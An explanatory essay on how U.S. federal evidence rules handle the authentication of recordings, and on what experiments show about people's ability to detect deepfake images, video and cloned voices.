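# Human detection of synthetic media as a safeguard for evidence in court

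## How courts decide whether a recording is genuine

Authentication is the step in a trial at which a party shows that an exhibit is what that party says it is, for example that a video shows the fight it seems to show. Synthetic media are images, audio or video that someone has generated or materially altered with artificial intelligence (AI). A deepfake is a piece of synthetic media that passes for a genuine recording of a real person or event. American law leaves most disputes about authenticity to judges and jurors, who examine the exhibit and weigh witnesses' testimony. But studies often find that people do little better than guessing when they try to identify deepfakes. This raises the questions of how well human judgement protects a court against fabricated recordings, and how much proof of authenticity a court should require before it relies on a recording.

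This section mostly concerns the Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern trials in U.S. federal courts. State rules tend to resemble them. Minnesota's Rule 901 keeps wording that the federal rule had before its 2011 restyling (Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes, *Rule 901. Requirement of Authentication or Identification*), and Berman (2026) points out in *My Old Friend, “Conditional Relevance,” May Not Be Dead* that Maryland has a rule very similar to federal Rule 104(b).

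### One video, from offer to verdict

Suppose a bystander films a forty-second clip of a punch that breaks a man's jaw outside a lodge in a national park. The location puts the case in federal court, where a prosecutor charges another man, whose face appears in the clip, with assault. The prosecutor, who wants the jury to see the clip, is the proponent of the exhibit, and the defendant, who wants to keep it out, is the opponent.

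The prosecutor begins by laying a foundation, meaning some evidence of what the clip is. The simplest way is to call the bystander, who testifies that she stood by the door, filmed on her own phone, and recognises in the clip what she saw that night. The defence lawyer objects that the clip is not authentic: somebody, the defence suggests, has put the defendant's face on another man's body. The judge rules on the objection, if need be after a hearing out of the jury's presence. (Hearsay and unfair prejudice have rules of their own, so a clip can pass authentication and still stay out.)

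If the judge admits the clip, the defence can still dispute it before the jury. Rule 104(e) preserves its right to cross-examine the bystander, call an expert on video forensics and argue in closing that the clip is a fake. The jurors are the factfinder, which means they decide what happened, and they give the clip whatever weight they think it deserves, which may be none. In a trial without a jury, the judge decides both whether to admit the clip and how much weight to give it.

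Jurors normally announce only a verdict of guilty or not guilty. Nobody asks them whether they thought a recording was real, and they may not have agreed about it. In United States v. Paycer (2025), which concerned a defendant's earlier misconduct rather than a recording, a federal appeals court refused to require jurors to agree unanimously on a preliminary fact before they could use the evidence that depended on it. The court feared "interminably complex" deliberations, according to the extract that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the judges and lawyers who draft changes to the rules, reprinted for its May meeting. Outsiders can therefore learn very little from a verdict about whether a fake deceived the jury. Evidence on that has to come from other sources, chiefly experiments.

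### What the judge has to believe, and what the jury could believe

Federal Rule of Evidence 901(a) requires the party offering an exhibit to produce enough evidence "to support a finding" that the exhibit is genuine, meaning it is what that party says it is. The Supreme Court explained how this sufficiency standard works in Huddleston v. United States (1988). The judge considers all the evidence in the case and decides whether a jury could reasonably find the disputed fact more likely than not. The judge does not weigh the witnesses' credibility or decide whether the fact is true.

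Most other questions of admissibility fall under Rule 104(a), which requires that the judge personally be persuaded. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules gives the example of an "excited utterance", a remark allowed despite the ban on hearsay because the speaker was still under the stress of a startling event. The judge decides whether the speaker was under that stress, and the Supreme Court held in Bourjaily v. United States (1987) that the standard is a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. The judge may consider material that the jury could never see, because the only rules of evidence that bind the judge at this stage are those on privilege.

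Both standards use the test of "more likely than not", but the preponderance standard requires the judge to be persuaded that the recording is genuine, while the sufficiency standard requires only that a reasonable juror could be. The sufficiency standard is therefore not simply a lower threshold of proof, such as 20% instead of 51%. Suppose the judge in the assault case finds the bystander evasive, dislikes the look of the clip, and puts the chance that it is genuine at 35%, but recognises that a sensible juror could believe the bystander. The judge would admit the clip under the sufficiency standard and exclude it under the preponderance standard. The choice of standard matters only for exhibits like this one, which do not persuade the judge but could reasonably persuade a juror. A good deepfake supported by a plausible witness could easily be one of them.

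Trial judges sometimes decide for themselves whether evidence is genuine, when they should decide only whether a reasonable juror could find it genuine. In United States v. Evans (2013), the trial judge heard three government witnesses, found them all credible, and excluded the defendant's Idaho birth certificate as not genuine. The appeals court held that this was an error because an official certificate gave a juror enough to find the document genuine, and the judge should not have weighed it against the witnesses' testimony. A judge who excluded the assault clip because a defence expert seemed more believable than the bystander would be open to the same criticism.

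In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the committee's chair, Furman (2026), calls Rule 901(a) a "low standard", and courts describe it similarly. In United States v. Vayner (2014), the appeals court in New York wrote that the bar "is not particularly high" (quoted in Alexi, *What is the legal test required by Rule 901*). The government still failed to meet it in that case, because it offered a printout of a social media profile without enough evidence that the defendant had made the page, and the court threw out the conviction.

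Before the federal rules existed, some courts required much more. An opinion on FindLaw describes a multi-part test from United States v. McKeever, a 1958 decision. The proponent of a sound recording had to show, among other things, that the machine's operator was competent, that nobody had made "changes, additions or deletions", how the recording had been preserved, and who was speaking. The opinion calls Rule 901 "less rigid", which seems fair because the present rule, unlike the old test, does not require the proponent to rule out tampering from the start.

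Nearly the same question can fall under both standards. If a voice on the assault clip boasts afterwards of having broken the man's jaw, the prosecutor can get around the hearsay rule by showing that the defendant made the statement. The defendant may reply that the voice is not his. In United States v. Gil (1995), an appeals court treated this as a matter of authenticity and left it to the jury on a modest showing. In United States v. Brinson (2014), another court required the government to prove to the judge, by a preponderance, that the defendant had spoken. Daniel Capra, a law professor and the reporter to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, thinks the stricter reading is correct. So federal judges already decide who is speaking on a recording, at least when the words are a party's confession.

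### Why the jury has the last word

Rule 104(b) gives the jury its role in deciding whether a recording is genuine. When an exhibit's relevance depends on some further fact, the proponent need only offer enough evidence for a jury to find that fact. The judge may admit the exhibit on the condition that this evidence comes later, so the jury can watch a clip before the bystander testifies about it.

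The drafters of the rule explained it in 1972 with the example of a letter. As Berman quotes them, a letter "purporting to be from Y" proves nothing against Y unless Y wrote or authorised it. Likewise, the clip proves nothing about the assault unless it records one. Jurors can grasp this without legal training, and they will presumably ignore the letter if they decide that Y never wrote it, so it is fairly safe to show it to them. Showing them a coerced confession is riskier, because they might well believe it and use it even though the law forbids its use.

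The committee put the same reasoning in writing in 2026, in a draft note to an amended Rule 104 that Furman attached to his report. According to the note, a lower standard is suitable where "the jury is in as good a position as the court" to settle the fact and there is "little to no risk" of misleading it. Rule 901 is listed as one of the rules that fit this description. Jurors might be as good as judges at recognising a fake even if both are bad at it. But if jurors commonly take fakes for genuine recordings, the claim that there is little risk of misleading them is harder to defend. In the same report, in a draft note to a possible Rule 901(c) on deepfakes, the committee observes that deepfakes "have become more difficult to detect by jurors". In his memorandum for the May meeting, Capra called the existing rule "so permissive" that it leaves almost all questions of authenticity to the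 jury.

The proposed amendment to Rule 104 would add the preponderance standard to Rule 104(a) and remove the idea of "conditional" relevance from Rule 104(b), on the ground that all relevance is conditional on something. It would not change the sufficiency standard for authenticity, which is set by Rule 901(a). U.S. Courts is taking public comments on the amendment until 15 February 2027, and the current text applies in the meantime.

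### Ways of proving that a recording is genuine

Rule 901(b) lists ten kinds of adequate proof as "examples only", so a proponent may use any of them, combine several or find another way. Some rely much more than others on human sight or hearing.

The prosecutor used the bystander as a witness with knowledge under Rule 901(b)(1). New York State Courts' *9.02 Methods*, a guide to that state's evidence law, describes this method as "perhaps the most common". It depends on the witness seeing the event accurately and then judging correctly whether the clip matches it. It also depends on her honesty, because someone who fabricated a video can swear that it is genuine. Even an honest witness who was there may not notice that a second punch or a few spoken words have been added to the clip. A witness who was not there and only recognises the defendant's face is doing the same task as the volunteers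 in deepfake experiments, with the advantage of knowing the person.

Rule 901(b)(3) allows an expert witness or the factfinder to compare the disputed item with one the parties have already shown to be authentic. A court could give jurors an undisputed video of the defendant and ask them to judge whether the man in the disputed clip has the same face, build and walk. Jurors making this comparison rely only on their eyesight. An expert may do better by measuring the file with instruments, or may also rely on eyesight and just look more closely.

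Under Rule 901(b)(5), a witness may identify a speaker by ear alone after hearing the voice "at any time", live or through a recording, in circumstances that connect it with that speaker. Unlike a lay witness identifying handwriting, the witness may have become familiar with the voice because of the lawsuit. *Voice Identification* (2018), a section of the textbook *Understanding Evidence*, puts the standard at "minimal familiarity".

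A court can find a recording authentic on little evidence. In Burnley v. Valentin, a 2026 Virginia case about a disputed settlement, one party produced a recording of a telephone call and the other said the voice was a deepfake. After a hearing, the court found the recording authentic because a person who knew the defendant's voice had identified it. The court relied on the general rule about witnesses with knowledge, although the proof was voice recognition. Capra told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules that such testimony may satisfy the present standard, but that if it does, the standard is too low, because cloned voices can fool people who know the speaker.

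Some ways of authenticating a recording don't rely on anyone's sight or hearing. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a proponent can describe a process or system and show that it gives accurate results, which suits footage from a fixed security camera that nobody was watching. Rule 902 lists items that are self-authenticating, meaning they need no outside evidence of authenticity to be admitted. Most of its categories require some kind of seal, signature or certificate, as Beckman (2025) explains in *Trust, But Verify*. Official publications, newspapers and trade labels are exceptions.

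For digital recordings, the useful categories are Rules 902(13) and 902(14), both in force since 2017. Each lets the party offering the recording submit a written certificate from a qualified person instead of live testimony, with notice to the other side. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process or system, and the certificate attests that the system produces an accurate result. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. The copy is usually checked with a hash value, a short string of characters calculated from the file that will almost certainly change if a single bit does.

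A matching hash is strong proof that the file in the courtroom is the file that was on the phone. If that file was a deepfake when it reached the phone, the hash would still match and the copy would still be certified. Rule 902(13) has a similar limit. The committee's note to the rule, which Furman quotes, leaves the opponent free to object that the information is unreliable. In the assault case, the certificate would rule out the possibility that the police altered the clip after seizing the phone, but not that the bystander faked it before then.

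When authentication relies on human perception, the witness who vouches for a recording, the judge who rules on it and the jurors who weigh it may each check it by eye or ear. These checks probably offer less protection than three independent safeguards would, because a fake good enough to deceive an honest witness has a fair chance of deceiving the judge and jurors too.

### How researchers score people's judgements

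Detection experiments usually show people a mixture of real and synthetic items and ask which are which. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is the most quoted result, but it can mislead by itself. The detection rate and the false alarm rate are more informative. The detection rate, or sensitivity, is the share of synthetic items that people call synthetic, and the false alarm rate is the share of real items that they call synthetic.

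The table imagines five people who each judge 100 real and 100 synthetic videos. The numbers are invented.

| How the person answers | Synthetic items called synthetic (detection rate) | Real items called synthetic (false alarm rate) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 50% |
| Calls everything real | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| Calls nearly everything synthetic | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 50% |
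| Has some skill and tends to trust | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 65% |
| Has some skill and tends to doubt | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 65% |

With equal numbers of real and synthetic items, accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of real items that the person correctly accepts:

accuracy = ½ × (detection rate + 100% − false alarm rate)

Accuracy is therefore 50% whenever the detection rate equals the false alarm rate, whether both are 0%, 50% or 90%. This is called the chance level because guessing would give the same score. A person who scores 50% may have been guessing or may have judged every recording genuine, and the accuracy figure doesn't show which.

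Response bias is a tendency to answer "real" or "fake" regardless of what the item shows, and it can matter to a court as much as skill does. The last two people in the table are equally accurate, but the trusting one accepts 60 of the 100 fakes and rejects only 10 genuine videos, while the doubting one accepts 10 fakes and rejects 60 genuine videos. A jury of trusting people would be a poor defence against forgery, and a jury of doubting people would reject most genuine evidence.

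Experiments use an even mixture of real and synthetic items for convenience, but accuracy scores depend on the mixture. Someone who calls every video real would score 50% on an even mixture and 95% on a set of 95 genuine videos and 5 fakes, without detecting any fakes in either. The detection rate and false alarm rate do not depend arithmetically on the mixture, so they are better experimental results to apply in court. Together they also give a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the judgement "it looks real" supports the claim that a recording is genuine.

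### Two ways to be wrong

A court can err by accepting a fake recording or by rejecting a genuine one. In the assault case, a fake clip could send an innocent man to prison. If the clip is genuine but the court excludes it or the jurors don't believe it, a guilty man may go free, and the victim loses the best evidence of what happened to him.

Those harms are reversed when the defendant offers the recording, such as a video that shows the other man swinging first. A fake could then help acquit a guilty defendant, and rejecting a genuine video could lead to the conviction of an innocent one. A stricter test of authenticity therefore doesn't inherently favour the defence or the prosecution. It disadvantages whoever needs the recording, especially a party who cannot afford an expert to defend it. In a civil case, either mistake may lead to the loss of money, a job or custody of a child. An opponent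 can also try to get a genuine recording rejected by calling it fake, a move known as the deepfake defence.

Jurors can correct a judge's mistake more easily when the judge admits a fake than when the judge excludes a genuine clip. They may still reject a fake, but they never see an excluded clip and can only make up for its absence by reaching the correct verdict on other evidence. This is a reasonable argument for setting a low threshold for admitting doubtful exhibits, provided that jurors reject convincing fakes reasonably often.

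## Online experiments with the general public

Most of the evidence on whether jurors would reject convincing fakes comes from volunteers who take part at home, on a phone or laptop, and have no case to decide. In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024) asked 1,276 people to tell authentic images, sound clips and videos from synthetic ones. The average score was 51.2%, close to chance.

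### A test that imitated a news feed

The participants lived in North America and spoke fluent English. Cooke and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, a website where people do research tasks for money, and paid them $11.40 an hour. The sample roughly matched the US population in age and sex, and about a fifth of the participants were 65 or older.

The researchers wanted to know how well people detect synthetic media while browsing social media, so they designed the survey as a scrolling page that resembled a news feed. They told participants to go at their normal browsing speed and reminded them a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. The clips lasted five or six seconds, and participants could replay them. The researchers didn't tell participants what share of the items was synthetic or whether their answers were right. The items had no captions, comments or sources,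 so participants could judge them only by what they saw and heard.

Participants scored 49.4% on images, 50.7% on silent video, 53.7% on audio and 54.5% on video with sound. For video with sound, participants chose among four answers: all real, only the picture synthetic, only the sound synthetic, or both synthetic. Random guessing among four answers would not give 50%, so that score is hard to compare with the others.

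Participants were right about 64.6% of the authentic items, a false alarm rate of about 35%, but only 38.8% of those with synthetic content. They tended to answer "real", and did so almost as often for synthetic items as for authentic ones.

Accuracy varied with the content, from 46.6% on pictures of human faces to 54.7% on landscapes, with food and animals in between. People did slightly better on clips in a language they spoke fluently (54.5%) than on clips in a foreign one (51.3%). They did worse when synthetic video came with genuine sound (43.4%) than when both were synthetic (49%), perhaps because a fully synthetic clip has more places for a flaw to show. The mixed clips matter most for evidence, because someone could make one by putting a defendant's face into a video of an assault and keeping the original sound.

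All the synthetic material was older than 2024. The synthetic faces came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), a type of image generator that newer systems have mostly replaced. Cooke and colleagues confirmed that fakes published by other people were fake by finding visible or audible flaws in them, so no flawless fake from those sources could have been included. The experiment therefore measured how well people browsing quickly could detect an early generation of fakes, some with known flaws. The result raised the question of whether people can detect synthetic media at all, and the evidence from later experiments is more complicated.

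### Averages over many experiments

Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, pooled the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.54%, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of averages reasonably compatible with the data) of 48.87% to 62.10%. Because that range includes 50%, they reported that people were not significantly better than chance. The range also includes 60%, so the result does not show that people were only guessing.

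Detection accuracy was highest for audio at 62%, followed by video at 57%, images at 53% and text at 52%. The range for each medium included 50%. The audio figure comes from only eight results, and its range of 38% to 83% is too wide to support much of a conclusion about voices.

Diel and colleagues also pooled results as odds ratios, which implied a detection accuracy of 39%, well below chance. The two figures need not conflict. Cooke and colleagues' participants scored 51% overall but 39% on synthetic items because they tended to answer "real".

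A newer meta-analysis, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), covers only still pictures of faces. It combined 36 studies with 13,197 participants and found an average accuracy of 56.1%, which it reported as above chance. The earlier review also found an average around six percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing, but reached the opposite verdict on whether people beat chance. Stockner and colleagues also found that people did better on real faces than on fake ones, and that results varied a great deal from study to study.

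Frank and colleagues tested how well people in several countries could detect synthetic images, audio and text. According to Kim and Kim's (2026) summary in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, people often found the synthetic samples nearly indistinguishable from human-made ones. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a paper mainly about synthetic evidence photographs, also describes cross-country results that were often at or below chance, so poor performance is not limited to American volunteers.

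### Newer experiments with images

Microsoft researchers collected far more answers by turning the test into a game. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) covers about 287,000 judgements by some 12,500 people worldwide who played in the first week of August 2024. Each game showed 15 images, one at a time, from a pool of about 350 real and 700 synthetic ones. Players were right 62% of the time.

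The average player classified more than 50% of the images correctly, but about two thirds of the images shown were synthetic, so someone who called every image AI-generated would have done better, scoring about 67%. Players recognised 63% of the synthetic images. Based on the published totals, they also mistook about 41% of the genuine photographs for synthetic ones.

Roca and colleagues wanted a fair sample of the images people see online, including some with obvious flaws, rather than a set chosen to fool people. The three images that players misjudged most often were all real photographs from the US national archives. Only 12.6% of answers were right for a photograph of American troops in Afghanistan, in which a fast shutter had frozen the helicopter's rotor blades. A genuine exhibit can look fake because of the camera settings or the light.

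The players scored below 50% on two kinds of synthetic image, GAN faces and inpainted photographs. The researchers made the inpainted photographs by using AI to replace a single object or area in a real one. Most of an inpainted picture is genuine, so viewers have less to notice. Someone might use inpainting to add a knife to a photograph of a room.

Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, deliberately made the task hard. He ran captions of real photographs of men and women through the image generator Midjourney v7 several times each and kept the most realistic results. In 233 sessions of 20 images each, 165 users averaged 54% correct, and they barely improved when they played again. The average answer took about seven seconds. Users who answered quickly did about as well as if they had guessed, while those who looked for longer did better. Pavão estimates that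 right answers began to outnumber wrong ones at about 15 seconds.

More than 50,000 people scored much better in a study by Negar Kamali, Matthew Groh and colleagues, according to Kellogg Insight's *When Put to the Test, Are We Any Good at Spotting AI* (2025). The researchers also selected their synthetic images for realism, choosing 450 out of 3,000. Participants correctly identified 76% of the synthetic images and 74% of the real ones. When the researchers limited viewing time, accuracy on synthetic images was 72% after one second, 77% after five and 80% after ten. Simple portraits were harder to judge than group photographs, where the generator had more chances to get a hand or a shadow wrong.

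The highest scores came from Kim and Kim's test of portraits. Between August 2025 and January 2026, 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 each judged ten real portraits and ten synthetic ones. The synthetic portraits came from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, two leading systems in July 2025. Average accuracy was 85.2%, and half the participants scored at least 90%. These results are hard to reconcile with any general claim that people cannot recognise AI-generated faces.

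Kim and Kim claim only that average performance was high with these particular pictures, not that people have become better at spotting fakes over time. They recruited through social media and online communities and rewarded players with a score and a jokey title, so the test probably attracted people who enjoy such challenges. Participants also had four practice rounds, with feedback on whether they were right, before the real test began.

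Accuracy also varied widely between participants. It fell by about 24 percentage points for every forty years of age among phone users, and by about 9 among computer users. On phones, women in their fifties scored about 8 points below men of the same age, and women in their sixties 16 points below. No such gap appeared on computers, though few older people used one.

Participants who felt more confident in their ability to spot AI images were more accurate. Those who saw such images more often were also more accurate, though this link was weaker. Kim and Kim asked about confidence after the test, so participants may partly have been reporting how easy the twenty pictures they had just seen had seemed, which is less useful than a prediction made beforehand.

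### Newer experiments with video

Video generators can now make a clip from a written description alone, and this seems to be harder to detect than animating a photograph. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 18 real clips and 18 synthetic ones, without sound, and let them replay each clip as often as they liked. Five designers had made several versions of each synthetic clip and kept the best. Overall accuracy was 60%, but it depended heavily on the technique:

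- Participants recognised 79% of the clips that software had animated from a still image.
- They recognised 49% of the outpainted clips, in which AI had extended real footage beyond the edges of the original frame.
- They recognised 43% of the clips that Google's Veo 3 had made from text.

Participants correctly identified real footage 64% of the time. Of the real footage, they most often misjudged scenes of nature, which they took to be AI-generated slightly more than half the time.

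There were only six clips per technique, two for each of three themes, so a couple of unusually good or bad clips could have changed these figures substantially. Each technique also used its own software, which makes it hard to tell whether the technique or the software produced a given result. Still, the 43% figure for text-to-video means that viewers called most of those clips real, even though they could replay them.

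Participants in the study by Sarfraz and colleagues called about 57% of the synthetic clips and 36% of the real ones AI-generated. Half the clips were synthetic, and slightly less than half of all answers were "AI", so the results don't really support the researchers' claim that participants had a general bias towards assuming that videos were synthetic. Participants showed this suspicion only for certain kinds of scene.

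People do better with face swaps, at least those that anyone can make at home. In early 2025, an American judge asked a team at Northwestern University to fake a video of him chopping wood. The team replaced his face with other people's, but both human viewers and detection software struggled with the result. The team suspected that the moving camera and the small, partly hidden face made the video hard to judge, and that ordinary phone footage might be harder to judge than the polished clips researchers usually use.

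In *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) tested how well 200 people from Prolific could detect deepfakes, showing each person 60 videos. Half of them judged YouTube-style videos and averaged 74%. The other half averaged 78% on videos of everyday activities, such as drinking coffee, that volunteers had filmed at home on their own devices, along with versions in which publicly available tools had swapped the faces.

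This is probably the most encouraging result for a court, because the home videos look more like a bystander's clip than anything in the other experiments. But people's worst mistakes were mostly accepting the high-quality fakes as real, and they were overconfident when they judged a video to be real. The researchers also warn that professional visual effects or newer generators could produce fakes that are harder to spot.

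### Cloned voices

The International AI Safety Report 2026 gives a figure of 80% for voices, taken from *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025). The paper reports two experiments, and the 80% comes from the one that did not ask participants about AI. The figure is therefore not the share of cloned voices that people mistook for real, though it is easy to misread that way.

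Researchers used the commercial service ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 American speakers from two short recordings of each. In the first experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not tell them that some of the voices might be synthetic. When one clip was genuine and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners said "same person" about 80% of the time. They were not simply giving that answer for every pair, since the typical listener said "same person" only 11% of the time for two real people with similar voices.

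In the second experiment, 300 other listeners heard one clip at a time and said whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones. This was clearly better than guessing, but they still missed about four clones in ten.

The 80% figure is closer to the task of a witness identifying a speaker under Rule 901(b)(5), because the witness says whose voice it is, not whether a machine produced it. However, the listeners had never met the speakers, while a witness may know the voice well. The 61% figure is more relevant when someone has challenged a recording's authenticity.

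Longer clips and unscripted speech were easier to judge. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, the median score was 57% on clips of people reading aloud and 77% on clips of people answering questions in their own words. The average clip in the study lasted about five seconds, whereas a disputed phone call would usually be longer and less scripted.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners could not reliably recognise cloned voices. Fifty British listeners judged 58% of the cloned voices and 62% of the real ones to be human. The researchers had removed breaths, clicks and background noise from every recording, real or cloned, and every voice read from the same short text. Listeners therefore lacked many cues they might otherwise use, including the hesitations of ordinary speech. A forger could clean up a clone in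 the same way, although a very clean recording of a supposed argument in a car park might itself seem suspicious.

### Why the scores differ so much

The table compares eight of these experiments. Some entries are simple calculations from the published figures.

| Experiment | Material | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooke and colleagues | Images, audio and video from before 2024 | 39% | 35% | 51% |
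| Lavan and colleagues | Cleaned-up voice clones | 42% | 38% | 52% |
| Pavão | Hand-picked images of people | 52% | 44% | 54% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Silent video | 57% | 36% | 60% |
| Roca and colleagues | Typical online images | 63% | 41% | 62% |
| Barrington and colleagues | Voice clones | 61% | 33% | 64% |
| Kamali and colleagues, in Kellogg Insight | Hand-picked images of many kinds | 76% | 26% | 75% |
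| Kim and Kim | Portraits from July 2025 systems | 85% | 14% | 85% |

In every row but the last, people rejected at least a quarter of the genuine items.

Detection rates depend partly on the generator. The same phone users recognised 88% of Kim and Kim's Imagen 3 portraits and 80% of those from ChatGPT-4o. Images from newer generators aren't always harder to detect. GANs were the oldest technology in Microsoft's quiz and among the most deceptive, which Roca and colleagues attribute to training on amateur-looking photographs. Midjourney's images tend to have a glossy studio look that players had probably learned to recognise. But users can ask a modern generator for an amateur style to make a picture pass as a snapshot, and Roca and colleagues show examples that were not in the quiz.

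The subject of an image also matters, but the findings on faces conflict. Faces were the hardest images for Cooke and colleagues' participants, who scored 46.6% on them. In Microsoft's quiz they were the easiest, at 65% against 59% for landscapes, according to PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025). Cooke and colleagues suggest that people take in a face as a whole and so miss small flaws, while Roca and colleagues at Microsoft suggest that people know faces so well that flaws stand out. At most one of these can be the main explanation. A simpler possibility is that Cooke and colleagues' synthetic faces all came from GANs, whose images also fooled Microsoft's players. The type of generator may not fully explain the result, since Cooke and colleagues still found a small difference after allowing for it.

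The choice of items probably matters more than either. Pavão's participants averaged 54% and Kim and Kim's averaged 85%, though both studies used 2025 systems to make pictures of people. Pavão generated several versions of each picture and kept the best. Kim and Kim had each generator write its own prompt for recreating a real portrait, and used the resulting image. Kamali and colleagues tested the effect of selection more directly by running a second experiment with the same prompts but without choosing the most realistic images, and accuracy rose sharply.

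Whether hand-picked or average items better resemble a courtroom exhibit depends on the forger. A careless forger might submit the first thing the software produces. A more careful one could make fifty versions, show them to friends and submit only the one that nobody questions. Scores on hand-picked items therefore seem to me a better guide to how well people would detect a serious forgery.

Response bias accounts for some of the rest. Lavan and colleagues played the same 40 human recordings to two groups of listeners. The group that heard them among generic AI voices, which were fairly easy to recognise, called 81% of the human recordings human. The group that heard them among voice clones called only 62% of them human, because these listeners had become more suspicious of all the recordings. A juror who has just seen several excellent deepfakes might likewise doubt a genuine video.

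### How the volunteers differ from a jury

Federal juries consist of adult citizens who can follow a trial in English, and they include many people in their sixties and seventies. Cooke and colleagues' sample comes closest to this population. Barrington and colleagues' listeners had an average age of 35, Lavan and colleagues accepted nobody over 65, and Kim and Kim excluded anyone over 69. Pavão recruited participants mainly through personal and professional networks and thinks they knew more about AI than most people.

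If older people are worse at detecting fakes, a typical jury would do somewhat worse than these younger samples. Cooke and colleagues found that detection declined with age, especially for clips with sound. Kim and Kim also found a decline, which was steep among phone users and smaller among computer users. The smaller decline is probably a better guide to jurors, who would normally watch an exhibit on a courtroom screen. But Postiglione and colleagues found no effect of age, and neither did Barrington and colleagues, though the Barrington sample had relatively few older listeners.

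Lawyers can't easily pick out jurors who would be good at detecting deepfakes, and would learn little by asking prospective jurors about their confidence or their familiarity with deepfakes. In Postiglione and colleagues' experiment, participants' confidence before the test did not predict their scores. Familiarity with deepfakes did not improve scores in that experiment or in Cooke and colleagues'.

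Jurors have stronger reasons to try hard than online participants do. They have sworn an oath, and somebody's liberty or money depends on their decision, whereas a Prolific worker earns the same for a wrong answer and gains by finishing early. Several teams removed participants who failed attention checks, which excludes the least careful workers but doesn't give the others a reason to try harder. It isn't clear how much extra effort would improve detection. Kim and Kim cite a 2021 experiment by Köbis and colleagues in which financial incentives did not make people better at detecting deepfakes.

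More time would probably help jurors. They may watch an important clip several times, and it may last much longer than five seconds. Kamali and colleagues' participants scored eight points higher when they had ten seconds instead of one. Pavão also found better results with longer exposure, as did Barrington and colleagues. Jurors can also talk to one another, which none of these participants could do.

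Training is less certain to help. Diel and colleagues found an average accuracy of 65% in experiments that tried to improve performance, for example by giving feedback, adding AI support or exaggerating a fake's flaws. But in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic voices without making their answers more accurate.

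Two other differences would make a jury's task harder. The synthetic items in these experiments came from systems available in 2025 or earlier, and a forger preparing for a trial now can use better ones. Jurors may also have no reason to be suspicious, whereas nearly all the participants knew that some items were fake and that their job was to find them. Unless the opponent challenges a recording, jurors see an exhibit that a judge has admitted and a witness has vouched for, and they are probably thinking about what it shows. Barrington and colleagues' first experiment is the closest match, because its listeners had been told nothing about AI. They accepted a clone as the real speaker about four times out of five.

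## Experiments with evidence photographs, judges and lawyers

Most of the volunteers in those experiments judged faces, voices or scenery, and they weren't recruited for their knowledge of law. Two studies from 2026 are more relevant to courts. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Jinzhe Tan, Ali Ekber Cinar and Karim Benyekhlef, of law faculties in Montreal, tested lay people on the kind of photographs parties file in small civil disputes. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier, of Florida State University, tested a large group that included judges, lawyers and law students. The abstract of their article appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026).

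### Photographs from civil disputes

Tan and colleagues collected 200 real photographs from public image collections and the web, twenty in each of ten categories. The categories included car damage, spoiled food, defective clothing, broken electronics, delivered parcels and receipts, all common exhibits in consumer and insurance claims. The researchers left out anything that looked professionally staged because they wanted the poor light, blur and clumsy framing of pictures that people take to support a complaint.

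To make the fakes, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can analyse pictures, write a detailed description of each real photograph. They gave each description to six image generators, which made one picture each, for a total of 1,200 synthetic counterparts. They did not pick out the most convincing results. They altered only the pictures from Tencent's Hunyuan-Image-3.0, masking the bottom 8% to hide a visible watermark.

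The 136 participants each judged ten real and ten synthetic pictures. They labelled each one "real", "synthetic" or "unsure", rated their confidence from 1 to 7 and gave reasons. Excluding the 5.4% of answers that were "unsure", they were right 64.8% of the time. They recognised 65.4% of the synthetic pictures and mistook 35.8% of the real ones for synthetic. Players of Microsoft's online quiz scored 62% on typical internet images, so evidence photographs, such as one of a dented bumper, don't seem much easier or harder to judge.

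Detection depended heavily on the generator. The last column of the table gives the average for four AI models that judged the same pictures.

| Source of the picture | Share that people called synthetic | Share that AI models called synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 40.3% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% |
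| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 5.9% |
| Real photographs | 35.8% | 0% |

People could tell the best fakes from real photographs a little better than chance, although they accepted about half of the fakes. They called 48.5% of the Gemini-3-Pro-Image fakes synthetic, compared with 35.8% of the real photographs. On an even mixture of the two, those rates give an accuracy of about 56%. With roughly 200 judgements per generator, the difference from 50% is probably not due to luck. Tan and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they describe people's results on Gemini-3-Pro-Image and Flux-2-Max as indistinguishable from a coin toss.

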